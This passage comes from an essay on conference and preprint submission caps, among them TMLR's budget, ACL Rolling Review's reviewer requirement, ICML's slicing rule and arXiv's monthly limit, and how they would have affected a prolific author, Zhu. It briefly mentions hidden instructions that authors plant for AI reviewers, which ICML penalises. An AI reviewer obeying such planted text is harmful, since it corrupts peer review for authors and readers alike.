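Every author on a paper must have enough budget left, so a student can't submit with a supervisor who has used up theirs, even if the student's own budget is untouched. TMLR rejects more than half of its submissions without full review, and these also count against the budget, which discourages careless submissions. Anyone who opens a second account to get round the quota risks a lifetime ban.

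An author could try to cheat by adding names so that each paper uses less of their budget. Shah examines this with a model in which the lead author's share of the credit is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/a). If *p* is 1, the budget used per paper falls exactly as fast as the lead author's credit, so padding the list gains the lead author nothing. TMLR's lower value is more generous to large teams but lets the lead author gain from padding. Under it, an author could earn 2 units of credit from two papers written alone, or about 3.2 from leading nine papers with nine names each. However, the eight added people would each use up their own budgets on papers that are not theirs.

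A journal can also link the quota to the quality of earlier submissions. JPART, a public administration journal, lets authors submit a third paper in a year if the journal sent at least one of the first two out for review. This rule hardly affects careful authors, but it blocks a third submission that year from someone whose first two papers were unsuitable.

### A reviewer for every paper

The ACL conferences on language processing share a reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review. It received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026, far more than its reviewers could easily handle. Its organisers apologised in *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* for not warning reviewers much sooner that they would have more papers to review.

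ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) has applied since October. Each submission must name a qualified person who will serve as a reviewer or chair, and one person can cover at most two submissions. If more than two papers name the same person, the organisers choose at random which two that person covers. Papers with no one to cover them enter a lottery for the remaining reviewing capacity, and the organisers may reject those that lose without reviewing them. If a named person drops out without finding a replacement, the organisers reject every paper that person was covering or co-authored.

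An author may also submit at most 20 papers in each reviewing cycle, and at most five as first author. The first-author limit is more useful against mass production, because the first author normally did most of the work. It would not affect a supervisor listed last.

According to the organisers, 38% of the May submissions, or about 6,500, came from authors with no available publication record. Some may have published before but had incomplete profiles, so the true share of newcomers was perhaps lower. The service now requires full profiles from all authors.

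The organisers considered giving newcomers one free submission, as ICLR and CVPR do, but found that most authors in this group had submitted only one paper anyway. A one-paper limit would therefore have reduced the load very little, though it would have helped more at ICLR, where authors with several such papers were common. The lottery controls the total, but it can reject a newcomer's only paper before anyone has read it.

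To make the rule less harsh, the organisers have widened the qualifications for reviewers and plan to match newcomers with mentors. The qualified person can also be someone other than an author, who takes on the reviewing after vouching that the paper is ready for consideration at a leading conference. This is better than ICLR's arrangement because a newcomer who finds a willing researcher doesn't have to offer authorship in return. It still favours people who know such a researcher.

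### Rules about content

A cap limits 20 original papers and 20 versions of one idea equally. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues describe a rule against "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on the same theme. An author's other ICML submissions count as earlier work. If two are on related topics, each must cite and discuss the other and include an anonymous copy of it, so that reviewers can see if one adds little to the other.

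ICML may reject every paper by any author of an offending submission, and it applies the same penalty to low-quality AI-generated work and to hidden instructions aimed at AI reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues warn group leaders that all their papers could be rejected even if they did not know what a co-author had done. This is hard on innocent students in other teams, but it gives a supervisor a strong reason to read each paper closely or co-author fewer.

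To check whether authors understand their work, STOC requires each 2027 submission to include a video in which one or more of them explain the paper. The video can be unpolished and will stay private, and the committee still judges the paper itself. Reviewers may consult the video if they suspect that AI wrote a paper its authors cannot explain. Since only one author has to appear, a student could present the work without the supervisor showing any knowledge of it.

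STOC also publishes all submissions and shows reviewers the authors' names. Reviewers can therefore notice when several papers share an author, but unknown authors lose the protection of anonymity. Everyone involved may use language models but must disclose how.

The preprint server arXiv does not peer-review submissions, but volunteer moderators check them. Gault (2026), a reporter for the technology site 404 Media, writes that arXiv has tightened its rules over the past year. In January it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. In May it announced one-year bans for researchers who submit unchecked AI-generated papers. Authors may still use AI if they disclose it and the research meets arXiv's standards.

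A one-year ban blocks dozens of papers from someone as prolific as Zhu, but only one from someone who posts one a year. Like ICML's penalty, it is harshest for the people who submit the most. Both penalties apply only after a violation, whereas a cap limits productive authors however good their work is.

arXiv added a cap in October as well, of two submissions per researcher in a calendar month and three active at any time. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors were taking up much of the moderators' time with low-quality papers. Other authors sometimes waited days or weeks as a result.

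### Why submissions grew anyway

ICLR's two new limits were too loose to stop submissions from roughly tripling between 2026 and 2027. If ICLR 2026 had 60,000 authors, which is a guess, 0.2% of them would be 120 people. Cutting each of them from 30 papers to 20 would have removed at most 1,200 papers, or 6% of that year's total. The one-paper rule could have removed some of another 8% of submissions, which had no qualified reviewer and came from authors with several such papers.

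Neither rule limits how many new people submit, or stops established authors from going from two papers to six. The growth therefore shows that a cap of 20 cannot control the total when so many people can produce a paper quickly. The cap may still have restrained the most prolific authors, and a lower one might work. Nobody knows how many papers people would have submitted without the limits, and the 60,000 may include some that ICLR later rejected for exceeding them.

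The early figures from arXiv are similar. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September and a record 42,152 in October, the first month of its cap. The 4% rise was slightly above the average of about 3% a month since September 2024. One month is too short to judge the policy, but it had no obvious effect on the total. Moderators may still have saved some time if the worst offenders now post less, because those authors' papers took more than their share of moderators' time.

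### What the rules would have meant for Zhu's papers

Most of these rules would hardly have changed Zhu's output in 2025. Each venue sets its own cap, and nobody adds up an author's papers across them. One person could submit 20 papers to ICLR, 25 to CVPR and 20 to a single cycle of ACL Rolling Review, 65 in all, without breaking any cap.

The 89 NeurIPS papers were also almost certainly at workshops, which a conference's main-track rules may not cover. Adopting ICLR's cap of 20 at each workshop would probably have made no difference, because nobody has counted more than ten of Zhu's papers at any one workshop. A single cap of 20 across all the NeurIPS workshops would have cut his total by 69.

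The newcomer limit would not have stopped the programme either. Algoverse gives each team a mentor, and the limit does not apply if the mentor is an author and has one paper at a listed venue. Zhu seems to qualify at ICLR, since *NovelHopQA* was in the main proceedings of EMNLP, which is on ICLR's list. *MiSCHiEF* probably qualifies its student authors too, because EACL is also listed. The rule may even help Algoverse's business, since a student with two projects and no contacts in the field now has a practical reason to pay for a course that comes with a published mentor.

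TMLR's quota would have been much tighter. Zhu could have submitted seven papers a year if each had seven authors, as *ERGO* does, or 15 if he also reviewed for the journal.

ACL Rolling Review's rule would have had the largest effect if the workshops had used it. To guarantee reviews for 89 papers, Algoverse would have needed 45 qualified people, each of whom might have had to write up to ten reviews. With dozens of teams, the company might have found that many among its mentors and their colleagues, though not all of its mentors would have qualified. It would then have been contributing reviews in return for those that volunteers gave its customers' papers. Any papers it could not cover would have gone into the lottery.

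Zhu could also stay within any cap by leaving his name off some papers. A low cap might push him to decide which papers he had really contributed to. If those alone exceeded the cap, he could meet it honestly only by submitting fewer papers, since a team may not leave out someone who qualifies as an author.

A cap on papers per author does not limit how many papers a company submits. If Zhu's name were left off, reviewers would still have the same number of papers to read. Organisers could try counting papers by institution instead, but students could then list their schools as their affiliations.
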